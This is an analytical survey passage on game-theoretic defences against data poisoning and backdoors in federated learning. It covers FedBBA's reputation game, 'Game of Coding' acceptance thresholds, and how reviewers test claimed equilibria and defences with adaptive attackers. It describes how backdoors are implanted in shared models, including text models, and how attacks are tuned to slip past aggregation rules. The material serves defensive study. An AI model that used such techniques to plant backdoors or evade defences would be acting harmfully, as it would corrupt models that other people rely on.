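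R + θ − λρ,

where θ is a constant that sets the score of an update with no poisoned data. The attacker wants to maximise the sum of weight times ρ over its clients, and the server wants to minimise it. Poisoning more data makes the backdoor stronger but reduces the client's weight.

To turn these scores into weights, the server divides each by the sum of all the scores. That sum depends on every client's ρ, so Wehbi and colleagues replace it with a constant C, the sum with no poisoning. Each malicious client then contributes

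[(R + θ)ρ − λρ²]/C.

The slope in ρ is proportional to R + θ − 2λρ. Setting it to zero gives the attacker's best response,

ρ* = (R + θ)/(2λ),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If R and θ are both 0.5 and λ is 1, the attacker poisons half of each malicious client's data. This halves the client's score from 1 to 0.5, and its contribution is 0.25/C. If its reputation falls to 0.1, the attacker's best share falls to 0.3.

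Substituting ρ* into the contribution gives (R + θ)²/(4λC), which falls as λ rises. The server therefore chooses the highest λ available, which Wehbi and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments.

The server ends up at this limit because raising λ never lowers its payoff. Honest clients have ρ = 0 in the model, so a higher λ never affects them. In practice, a more sensitive detector penalises more honest clients with unusual data. Wehbi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tune the upper limit to balance this risk against the risk of missing malicious clients. This tuning, rather than the equilibrium, therefore determines the strength of the defence. If each unit of λ also reduced the server's payoff by k through lost honest contributions, the server would minimise A/λ + kλ, where A is the sum of (R + θ)²/(4C) over the malicious clients. The best sensitivity would then be √(A/k),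 provided that this is within the permitted range and leaves ρ* at or below 1.

### What the surrogate game leaves out

Replacing the sum of the scores with C produces a surrogate game, and Wehbi and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium. They call it an approximate equilibrium of the original game but do not calculate the error.

The error is easy to calculate when all clients have the same reputation. Poisoning lowers the malicious clients' scores and therefore the sum, so their actual weights are higher than in the surrogate. With 30 per cent of clients malicious and R + θ = λ = 1, the attacker's best share of poisoned data is 0.54, compared with 0.5 in the surrogate, and its payoff is 0.089, compared with 0.075. The surrogate understates the payoff by about 16 per cent. The server still chooses the highest λ.

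The surrogate also seems unnecessary for the existence proof. For the attacker, Sion's minimax theorem, which Wehbi and colleagues use, requires only that the attacks achieving at least a given payoff form a convex set, whatever that payoff is. The payoff need not be dome-shaped. The original payoff meets this condition because it is a dome-shaped function of the attack divided by a linear one, and it also meets the corresponding condition for the server. The proof therefore applies to the original payoff as long as the sum of the scores stays positive.

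The payoff also makes two more serious simplifications. It treats the poisoned share ρ as the strength of the backdoor, although a small amount of poisoned data may be enough to implant one. It also assumes that suspicion rises in proportion to ρ, but the server cannot observe ρ and has to score the updates instead. An attacker may be able to design a heavily poisoned update that still scores well.

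The attacker also plans only one round at a time. In the surrogate, a client with a reputation of 1 contributes more to the attack than one with a lower reputation, so a patient attacker might behave honestly until its reputation reaches the cap and then begin to poison. A Markov game whose state includes reputations would account for this strategy.

### Results with up to 30 per cent malicious clients

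Wehbi and colleagues tested FedBBA on German and Belgian traffic signs. They used 300 clients with differing data, and the server selected 40 per round, up to 30 per cent of them malicious. The attacks used one trigger, one trigger at several strengths with different target classes, or several triggers that work only together. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after 100 rounds. RDFL and RoPE are earlier defences that look for unusual updates, using clustering and principal component analysis respectively.

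| Attack and data | No defence | RDFL | RoPE | FedBBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, German | 100 | 42.4 | 55.8 | 10.8 |
| One trigger, Belgian | 100 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 1.1 |
| Several strengths, German | 100 | 67.0 | 76.4 | 5.8 |
| Several strengths, Belgian | 100 | 56.1 | 49.0 | 4.9 |
| Combined triggers, German | 100 | 75.6 | 59.8 | 11.0 |
| Combined triggers, Belgian | 100 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 1.8 |

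With FedBBA, accuracy on ordinary signs was between 94.6 and 98.1 per cent, in every case within about 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy with no defence.

The success rates may vary considerably between runs. In a separate test on the German signs, Wehbi and colleagues shifted the balance between the two parts of the reputation score in equal steps. The success rates were, in order, 33, 16, 22, 41 and 21 per cent, which looks more like chance than a trend. They chose the even balance, which gave 16 per cent, while the main experiment on the same data gave 10.8 per cent.

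The attacker in these experiments also follows the game's formula when it chooses how much data to poison. The low success rates therefore show that FedBBA works against an attacker who behaves as the game predicts. Krum and the defence with clipping and noise performed much worse once Li and colleagues trained an attack against them. Wehbi and colleagues do not report a comparable test of FedBBA.

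## Paying participants so that attack is unprofitable

Some networks are open to anyone and pay participants for accepted work. One person can register a hundred machines, so nobody can count on an honest majority, and robust aggregation rules such as the median may fail. But if the operator rejects an attacker's work, the attacker earns nothing and its false results have no effect.

*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) builds a theory on this observation and describes two applications. The first is machine learning coordinated by a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, can hold money and apply fixed rules in public, but blockchains compute slowly, so the contract has to buy heavy calculations from outside machines. The second is an oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with outside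 facts such as a market price.

### Checking work before paying for it

The most direct way to make attack unprofitable is to pay only for work that passes a check. The tutorial *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) reviews two ways of checking an outsourced calculation. One is verifiable computing, in which the worker attaches a cryptographic proof that the contract can check quickly. Producing the proof can take more computation than the calculation does, and a single server can typically handle only about 100 million gates (elementary logical operations). Most verifiable computing methods also require exact arithmetic, whereas machine learning relies on rounding and random sampling.

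Optimistic verification treats a result as correct unless someone objects. The worker publishes the result with a short digital fingerprint that commits the worker to every intermediate value. A challenger repeats the calculation and, if its fingerprint differs, starts a dispute. The two sides reveal their values until they find the first step where they disagree, and the blockchain repeats only that step to see who is wrong. One honest challenger is enough to expose a wrong result, but the system often has to allow several days for objections. Rounding is again a problem, because two honest workers whose answers differ in the last digit have different fingerprints.

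Even an imperfect check can deter attacks if enough money depends on it. In an invented example from federated learning, the server tests each update on clean data of its own. An honest update passes with probability h and a poisoned one with probability m. The server pays P for a pass and keeps the client's deposit D after a failure. If poisoning brings the attacker an expected outside income of G, and both kinds of update cost the same to produce, honesty pays at least as well when

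(h − m)(P + D) ≥ G.

With h = 0.95, m = 0.15 and G = 4, the payment and the deposit must add up to at least 5. The share of potential attackers does not appear in the condition, so the scheme works equally well whether half of the clients or one in ten would attack for profit. But the scheme depends heavily on the test. A backdoor leaves ordinary predictions intact, so a poisoned update might pass 94 per cent of the time (m = 0.94), and the payment and deposit would then have to add up to at least 400.

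### Two reports and a threshold

If no affordable check exists, the operator can buy the same calculation twice and compare the answers. This is the simplest code in coding theory, the study of how redundancy lets a receiver correct errors. More efficient codes need a larger honest majority. For instance, a Reed–Solomon code that handles K tasks together needs at least K more honest nodes than attackers.

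The basic game of coding has one honest node and one attacker, and the operator, called the data collector, does not know which is which. The correct answer u lies between −M and M. The honest node reports u plus a random error between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is much smaller than M. The attacker knows u exactly and reports u plus noise it chooses. If the two reports differ by at most ηΔ, the collector accepts them and uses their average. Otherwise it rejects both.

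Two honest reports can differ by up to 2Δ, so η = 2 is the obvious threshold. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out that the collector may do better with a higher threshold, even though its answers would be less accurate, because it gets no answer when it rejects a pair.

Both sides' utilities depend only on the probability of acceptance (PA) and the mean squared error (MSE) of the estimate when the collector accepts. The collector's utility is non-decreasing in PA and non-increasing in MSE, while the attacker's utility increases with both. The two sides therefore share an interest in acceptance and disagree only about accuracy, so the game is not zero-sum.

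The contract's code is public, so the collector commits to η first and the attacker sees it before choosing its noise. The solution is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the collector assumes it will face the one that is worst for the collector.

### How far the attacker should go

A simplified attack shows the trade-off. Let Δ = 1 and η = 2, with honest errors spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The attacker shifts its report by a fixed distance, up or down at random so that the collector cannot subtract the shift.

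A shift of 1 always passes. The collector's error is half the sum of the shift and the honest error, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1/3)/4 = 0.33, compared with 0.17 for two honest reports. A shift of 2 passes only when the honest error has the same sign, which happens half the time, and the mean squared error is then 1.58.

Suppose the attacker maximises log MSE + k log PA, or equivalently MSE × PAᵏ, where k measures how much it values acceptance. If k = 1, a shift of 2 is worth 1.58 × 0.5 = 0.79 and a shift of 1 is worth only 0.33. If k = 3, the larger shift is worth 0.20 and the smaller one is still worth 0.33. The attacker is indifferent between them when k is about 2.25.

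An attacker who can choose any noise has better options than these two shifts. The attacker's best responses to a threshold of 2 are as follows.

| Value of acceptance, k | Probability of acceptance | Mean squared error when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 3.16 |
| 0.75 | 37% | 2.10 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.76 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.33 |

### Finding the equilibrium

The attacker can choose from infinitely many noise distributions, so the collector cannot find the equilibrium by checking each one. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues first solve a problem that does not involve the utilities. For each threshold, they find e(α), the largest error an attacker can cause if its reports must be accepted with probability at least α. A rational attacker always chooses a point on this curve, because below it the attacker could cause more error with the same probability of acceptance. The collector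 can therefore find the point on each threshold's curve that maximises the attacker's utility, then pick the threshold whose point gives the collector the highest utility.

For evenly spread honest errors and Δ = 1, their formula for an attack with a single size of shift simplifies to

e(α) = [(η + 2)² − 6(η + 2)α + 28α²/3]/4.

With η = 2, it gives 0.33 at α = 1 and 1.58 at α = ½, as before. At thresholds below 8/3, an attacker who wants a high rate of acceptance can do slightly better by choosing randomly between two shift sizes, but no more complicated pattern improves on this. At η = 2 and 90 per cent acceptance, for example, a constant shift of 1.2 causes an error of 0.490, while a mixture of shifts of 1 and 1.43 causes 0.493.

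This calculation assumes the collector averages the two reports, although another estimate might be more accurate. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, the average is the best estimate except near the ends of the range from −M to M. The collector cannot tell which report is honest, so the correct answer is equally likely to lie on either side of the average. Using the average everywhere adds at most (η² + 4)(η + 2)Δ³/M to the error, or 0.032 when η = 2, Δ = 1 and M = 1,000. The best estimate for more than two nodes is an open problem. A more accurate estimate could even hurt the collector, because the attacker might respond with noise that fails the check more often.

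The first example has an attacker with k = 0.75 and a collector whose utility is 25 × PA − MSE. With a threshold of 2, the collector accepts 37 per cent of the time with an MSE of 2.10, for a utility of about 7.2. Its best threshold is 6.75, which more than doubles acceptance to 81 per cent but raises the MSE to 10.07, for a utility of 10.1. At that threshold, the attacker's shift is about six times the largest error an honest node can make.

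In the formula, the probability of acceptance for this type of attacker grows in proportion to η + 2 until it reaches 1, while the mean squared error grows with the square of η + 2. A collector who gains in proportion to acceptance and loses in proportion to squared error therefore does best with an intermediate threshold.

Other utilities don't single out a threshold. In the second example, the attacker has k = 0.25 and the collector's utility is PA/√MSE. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report an equilibrium at η = 3.75, with 21.4 per cent acceptance and an error of 6.52. But PA and √MSE are both proportional to η + 2, so their ratio stays at 0.084 for every threshold from 2 to almost 25. All of these thresholds are equilibria, with acceptance ranging from 15 to 100 per cent, and the reported one is presumably just the one the numerical search happened to find.

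In the third example, the attacker values large errors even when the collector almost never accepts them, and the collector cares mainly about accuracy. The threshold is 2, and acceptance falls to zero. All three examples are calculations from assumed utilities that nobody measured on a working network.

### More identities and more honest nodes

A sequel with the same main title, *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024), allows one honest node and any number of attacking nodes under common control. The collector accepts if the highest and lowest reports differ by at most ηΔ, and uses their midpoint as its estimate. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that extra identities change neither the best threshold nor either side's utility at equilibrium, so the system resists Sybil attacks.

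Suppose the correct answer is 0, the honest node reports 0.5, one attacking node reports 2, and the threshold is again 2. The midpoint is 1.25. A second attacking node that reports 1 changes nothing, because the midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest reports. If it reports 0 instead, it becomes the lowest report and moves the midpoint to 1, which is closer to the truth. In general, when an attacker supplies both extremes, the honest report lies between them, which limits the error. If nine attacking nodes all reported 2, the midpoint would still be 1.25, but the average would be 1.85 and the median would be 2.

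According to the tutorial, extra honest nodes can lower the collector's utility. The collector doesn't know how many nodes are honest, so it sets its threshold for the worst case, a single honest node. The attacker knows the actual number and adjusts its noise accordingly.

Both outcomes occur in the examples above when a second honest node joins and the threshold stays fixed. In the first example, the attacker reduces its shift until it is always accepted, and the collector's utility rises from 10.1 to 17.6. In the second, with η = 3.75, acceptance falls from 21 to 12 per cent. The error also falls, from 6.5 to 5.3, but the collector's utility drops from 0.084 to 0.052. Acceptance now requires both honest reports to lie close to the false one, and this attacker cares too little about acceptance to reduce its shift much, even though it fails more often. No known general condition rules out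 such cases.

### An attacker with unknown preferences

To calculate the best threshold, the collector needs the attacker's utility, which it is unlikely to know. Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary*, let the collector learn by trying different thresholds. It can count how often reports pass, but it cannot measure the error directly without the correct answer. Because a rational attacker is always on the curve e(α), the collector can infer the error from the acceptance rate.

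The collector divides the range of thresholds into equal steps and tries each one k′ times. It estimates the acceptance rate at each threshold, reads the error off the curve, calculates its own utility and keeps the best threshold. Akbarinodehi and colleagues prove that its utility comes within λ of the maximum with probability above 1 − δ, provided that the steps are small enough and

k′ > (8ℓ²/λ²) ln(2T/δ),

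where T is the number of thresholds and ℓ is the largest rate at which the collector's utility can change with the acceptance rate.

This guarantee can require many rounds. In the first example, suppose the collector searches between 2 and 8 and wants to be 95 per cent sure of coming within 1 of the best utility. The theorem requires 17 thresholds and about 83,500 trials of each, or 1.4 million rounds in total. A second algorithm drops a threshold once it is clearly worse than another, which saves time when the thresholds differ greatly. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how many rounds a collector would need in practice.

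The proof also assumes that the attacker maximises its utility in each round without looking ahead. A patient attacker could fail every check at strict thresholds and behave well at loose ones. The collector would conclude that strict thresholds produce no answers and settle on a loose one, and the attacker would then switch to its real strategy. The tutorial lists defences against such attackers as an open problem.

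### From single numbers to gradients

Most results in machine learning are long lists of numbers, such as gradients. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-node game to lists of any size. The honest error is a random point in a ball of radius Δ, and the collector accepts if the distance between the reports is at most ηΔ. An attack's chance of passing is the share of the ball that lies within ηΔ of the attacker's noise. By symmetry, only the length of that noise matters. The best attack chooses the noise's direction at random and either fixes its length or alternates between two lengths, much as in the original game.

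Akbari Nodehi and colleagues give exact formulas for any number of dimensions, but a short calculation also gives the outcome for very long lists. In a ball with a million dimensions, almost every point lies close to the surface, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. With Δ = 1, the squared distance between an honest report and a false one with noise of length z is therefore very close to 1 + z². At η = 2, noise of length 1.72 almost always passes and noise of length 1.74 almost never does.

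The attacker can no longer do more damage by accepting a slightly higher risk of rejection, so it stays just below the limit, causing a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 0.5 for two honest reports. A lower threshold would restrict it further, since two honest reports are almost always about 1.41 apart. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues consider only thresholds of 2 or more, which never reject two honest reports, and leave lower ones to future work. But these figures depend on how the honest errors are distributed. If their size varied widely from one calculation to the next, as it may when nodes train on random batches, the limit would be much less sharp.

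### Participants who compete

A participant may also gain from a rival's mistakes. For example, two shops might pool their estimates of next month's demand and both receive the average. If shop A adds s to its report, the average moves by s/2. This misleads shop B, but A can subtract s/2 to recover the correct average. If A gains v for each unit of B's squared error, the lie earns it v·s²/4, so A always gains more by telling a bigger lie.

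Instead of accepting or rejecting the reports, the operator could charge each shop f times the squared difference between them. If B is honest, the lie raises A's expected charge by fs², and A does best by being honest whenever f exceeds v/4. Honest shops also pay something because their estimates naturally differ, but the operator can return the average charge as a flat payment.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other pair of fixed additions is one. But it depends on each shop expecting the other to be honest, because the charge penalizes disagreement rather than falsehood. If f = v/2 and A expects B to add 1, A's best response is to add 2. The operator can reduce this overshoot by raising the charge, but a shop that expects its rival to lie will still want to lie at least as much.

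### Whether attackers want acceptance

The main objection to all these schemes is that an attacker may have another source of income, or may want to do damage for its own sake. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues reply that an attacker gains more than the reward when the collector accepts a false report, because only accepted reports can influence the result. For example, someone who distorts the price reported by an oracle can profit by trading on the error.

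This is a good reply for attackers who want wrong answers. An attacker who has no interest in the reward and wants only the largest average squared error per round corresponds to k = 1 in the table above. Its reports still pass a threshold of 2 almost half the time. Outside payments for larger errors in accepted answers would lower k, leading to fewer and worse answers without stopping the system completely.

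The reply does not cover an attacker who wants the collector to get no answer. A rival might pay a node to keep a price service offline. The node only has to report a value more than (η + 1)Δ from the truth for the collector to reject every pair. Raising the threshold does not help, because the attacker sees the new threshold and reports a value even further from the truth. In the tutorial, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding fails if attackers place no value on acceptance, just as in classical coding theory. They consider attackers who do value it more realistic in networks that pay for work, and note that the designers of Ethereum, a large blockchain, also assume rational participants. That assumption shows what designers expect, but it is not evidence of how attackers behave.

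The acceptance rule makes this kind of sabotage easier in networks with an honest majority. If one node in ten is an attacker, the median gives a good answer whatever that node reports, but under a rule that compares the highest and lowest reports, the node can block every answer by itself, though it forfeits its reward. An operator who expects sabotage and can rely on an honest majority is better off with the median.

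The limit on the error, by contrast, does not depend on the attacker's motives. As long as one node is honest, a false report can pass only if it is within (η + 1)Δ of the truth, so the collector's estimate can be off by at most (η + 2)Δ/2. With the first example's threshold of η = 6.75, the limit is about 4.4Δ. If every node is dishonest, there is no limit, because the attackers can agree on any answer.

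## Checking a claimed equilibrium and a claimed defence

A published equilibrium can fail because the strategies are not an equilibrium of the stated game, or because the game describes the real system badly. A reviewer can often settle the first point by calculation, so it makes sense to start there before running experiments that take more work.

### What each side could still gain

Exploitability is the total that the players could gain by deviating alone. To measure it, the reviewer holds the learner's strategy fixed and finds the attacker's best response, then holds the attack fixed and finds the learner's best response, and adds the two gains. In a zero-sum game with payoff K, this gives

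exploitability of (θ, δ) = (highest K the attacker can reach against θ) − (lowest K the learner can reach against δ).

In the one-example game, the attacker can move the example by up to 0.5. Suppose someone claims that a weight of 1 and no attack form an equilibrium, with a loss of 0.5. The attacker can raise the loss to 1 by moving the example, while the learner can't gain because it already has the best weight for clean data. The exploitability is therefore 0.5. At the true equilibrium, the weight and the shift are both 0.5 and neither side can gain, so the exploitability is zero.

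The equilibrium payoff always lies between the two terms of the formula, so exploitability also limits the error in the claimed payoff. Here the claim was 0.5 and the true value is 0.875, an error of 0.375. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define exploitability differently in *Approximate Exploitability*. They divide the sum of the gains, which they call NashConv, by the number of players, so the false claim would score 0.25 on their scale.

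This test takes little computation for Zhang and Zhu's simplified game, because the attacker's best response has a formula and the learner's is an ordinary training problem. It also detects cycles that their stopping rule can miss. When the attacker in the one-example game can move the example by 2, alternating best responses cycle in the simplified game, and the exploitability never falls below 4, even though the game's value is only 1.

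Classifiers with very different error rates can give the same equilibrium payoff, as they do on Zhang and Zhu's artificial data, so an exploitability of zero does not determine the error rate. The reviewer should ask for the range of error rates among these classifiers as well as the rate the algorithm reached.

With deep networks, neither best response has a formula. The reviewer has to train an attacker against the fixed model and retrain the model against the fixed attack. Either search may miss the best response, so the measured gains are only lower bounds on the true ones. A large gain disproves the claimed equilibrium, but a small one may just mean the search was poor.

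Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in games where they knew the exact maximum gain. Against a player who acts at random in a small poker game, their neural network found 86 per cent of that gain. In a much larger poker game, it found 99 per cent against a random player but only 69 per cent against one who always calls. An older method with hand-written poker rules found 65 per cent against the random player and 99 per cent against the one who always calls. Since each result is a lower bound on the maximum gain, a reviewer can run several methods and keep the highest result.

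Failing to find a weakness does not show that there is none. In the chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues, the learned opponent beat a program at an early stage of the program's training, but found no weakness after the program had trained for twice as long. They believe that the opponent never won a game against the later version and so had nothing to learn from.

Some algorithms use learned best responses to find the equilibrium. *ApproxED* (2023) does this by adjusting the strategies to minimise their approximate exploitability. A reviewer of the result should train new best responses, because the strategies may have adapted to weaknesses in the old ones.

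### Misjudged payoffs

A correct equilibrium is still a poor guide if the payoffs are wrong. In the two-by-two game of attack and defence, the defender believes that an attack costs 5 and therefore defends five times in six. Suppose the real cost is 4.5. An attacker who knows how often the defender defends then gains 0.5 from each attack on average, so it always attacks. The defender loses 6 when it defends and 10 when it does not, or 6.67 on average. An error of 10 per cent in one payoff has doubled the loss from the 3.33 expected at equilibrium.

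The opposite error is harmless, because if the attacker's real cost is 5.5, the attacker stays away and the defender loses only the 1.67 it spends on defence. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's cost should therefore defend more often than at equilibrium. Defending 95 per cent of the time costs 1.9 if nobody attacks, and deters every attacker whose cost is above 4.3.

The damage figures are uncertain too, because they usually come from simulations. If a defended attack does 5 units of damage instead of 4, the attacker again always attacks, and the loss rises to 7.5.

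Recomputing the equilibrium with the new payoffs does not reveal this danger. At an attack cost of 4.5, the defender defends 11 times in 12 in the new equilibrium, and its loss is still 3.33. Sagduyu and colleagues map their equilibria over a grid of attack and defence costs, which shows where behaviour changes from one type to another. In this example, though, such a map would put attack costs of 4.5 and 5 in the same region. The reviewer can see the doubled loss only by keeping the defender's old strategy while changing the payoffs.

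### How many nodes an attacker can hold

Every model in the preceding sections fixes the share of compromised nodes or a limit on it, and the results can depend heavily on that number. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier work on attacks meant to ruin the whole model assumed shares of 20 to 50 per cent. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so even 25 per cent would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered at most 0.1 per cent realistic for poisoned data and 0.01 per cent for false updates, because sending false updates requires breaking into the device. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of real attacks, and two of the four authors worked at Google.

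The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. The table gives the percentage accuracy when the server takes a plain average.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

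The losses are small because the server rarely picks a compromised client. If it picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are compromised, it picks a compromised one in about one round in 200. If 20 per cent were compromised, it would pick about ten per round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which is more than these figures support. Elsewhere they argue that a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent would matter commercially, and two of the losses to false updates are larger than that. Their figures for handwritten characters are also inconsistent, since a later passage gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates.

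Their accuracy measure is also generous. They report the model's best accuracy in any round, although they acknowledge that one huge update can ruin a plain average. The figures therefore apply to a server that tests the model regularly and keeps the best version. A server that releases the final round's model could do much worse.

The evidence for a simple defence is stronger. When the server limited the length of each update, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three data sets, even with 1 per cent of clients compromised.

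These shares are for networks of phones. If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupted hospital is 10 per cent of the network. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in such groups because the members have contracts and professional security staff. The researchers also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, which an open network that pays participants may be unable to do.

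A recent preprint, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports part of their argument. It tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tabular data, with ten of 100 clients chosen per round and no defence. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the data sets. When the clients had differing data, slow devices and unreliable connections, success depended much more on the attack and the data set. On one tabular data set, one attack stayed effective while three others mostly failed, but several attacks still worked well on images and text.

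Chen and colleagues regard shares of 1 to 10 per cent as realistic, which is 10 to 100 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for poisoned data. They also omit their results for attacks that ruin the whole model, calling those results incomplete. Their work therefore confirms that idealised tests exaggerate the danger, but it does not check the accuracy losses in the table.

They also underestimate attackers in one argument. They calculate that, when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, an attack has a 0.001 per cent chance of lasting five rounds. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are compromised, the chance that it picks at least one of them in each of five rounds is about 13 per cent.

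### Other attacks, other data and other seeds

The largest independent comparison of defences, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings, with every client taking part in every round. The table shows the average accuracy under eight attacks that use false updates, when clients send one gradient per round. "Similar" means all clients have the same mix of classes, and "different" means the mix varies between clients.

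| Rule | Digits, similar | Digits, different | Photographs, similar | Photographs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

On the digits, the median loses almost 40 points of accuracy when the clients' data differ. The attacks cause most of this loss, since without them accuracy falls by only about 3 points on average across the defences. On the photographs, Krum is 8 points more accurate than a plain average when the data are similar and 7 points less accurate when they differ. FLTrust is the most robust, but it needs clean data at the server. Testing a defence only on similar data therefore leaves out the harder case.

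The ranking also depends on the kind of attack. Against false updates, accuracy averaged 72.5 per cent with the median and 58.4 per cent with Krum across all the settings tested on the digits. Krum did better against attacks that start from poisoned data, limiting the attacker's success rate to 29 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the median.

Tests should include both more and less informed attackers. An attacker who knows everything gives a cautious estimate of how well the defence works, but a less informed one may give a better prediction. For example, one of Shejwalkar and colleagues' data attacks chooses false labels using a substitute for the real model, and it did less damage when the attacker guessed the model's structure wrongly. Tests should also vary what the defender knows. One version of the preparation for Li and colleagues' meta-Stackelberg defence assumes that the server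 knows how many clients are malicious and which attacks they use. A reviewer should give the server the wrong number of malicious clients and see how quickly the defence deteriorates.

Finally, the reviewer should repeat each experiment with different random seeds, which determine the starting model and the clients that take part. This matters most when attackers are rare, because a single run may include none and could then make the defence look perfect. With 0.01 per cent of clients compromised, 50 clients per round and 200 rounds, more than a third of runs would include no compromised client.

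Even with more attackers, a few runs may not be enough. The five success rates that Wehbi and colleagues reported for different reputation settings have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If that spread is due to chance, it would take about 16 runs to estimate the average success rate to within 5 points.

### An attacker who knows the defence

A list of standard attacks is a weak test of a defence, however long the list, because a real attacker can choose or design an attack for that defence. Zhang and colleagues average over eight attacks, which hides how each defence performs against the most effective one, and an attacker needs only that one. A reviewer should look for the worst result for each defence.

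Standard attacks may also be badly tuned. One attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparison makes changes small enough to pass for normal variation between clients. It cut average accuracy from 95.1 to 57.6 per cent on the digits, but only from 71.2 to 70.1 per cent on the photographs. They attribute the difference to a formula that set the attack's strength too low for the photographs. Someone who tested a defence only on the photographs might credit it with stopping an attack that was simply too weak.

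Shejwalkar and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. Their attacker knows the server's rule and searches for the false update that moves the rule's output furthest. With 0.1 per cent of clients compromised, the attacks had no effect after 5,000 rounds on the trimmed mean or on Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum would favour. When the server limited the length of updates instead, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. With 10 per cent compromised, the trimmed mean did worse on handwritten characters than the length limit, although in theory it tolerates 25 per cent.

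These results cover attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. Backdoors can be harder to stop, as Li and colleagues' attack on Krum showed. If the defence adapts during training, the attacker in the test should keep learning too.

Training an attacker against a fixed defence is the attacker's half of the exploitability calculation, so it has the same limitation. It can show that a defence fails, but if the attacker finds no weakness, the reviewer needs some evidence that it could have found one. One way to test this is to run the same attacker, with the same computing time, against an undefended system and against a defence with a known weakness. If it cannot break those, its failure against the new defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

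The reviewer should also look at how a successful attack works. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a strong Go program, though less easily when the program had more time to search. The opponent won by exploiting the way the software scored the end of the game, in positions that human players would have counted as wins for the program. An attack on a simulated network may likewise succeed only because the simulation accepts something a real server would reject, such as an email shifted by 1.6 million units.
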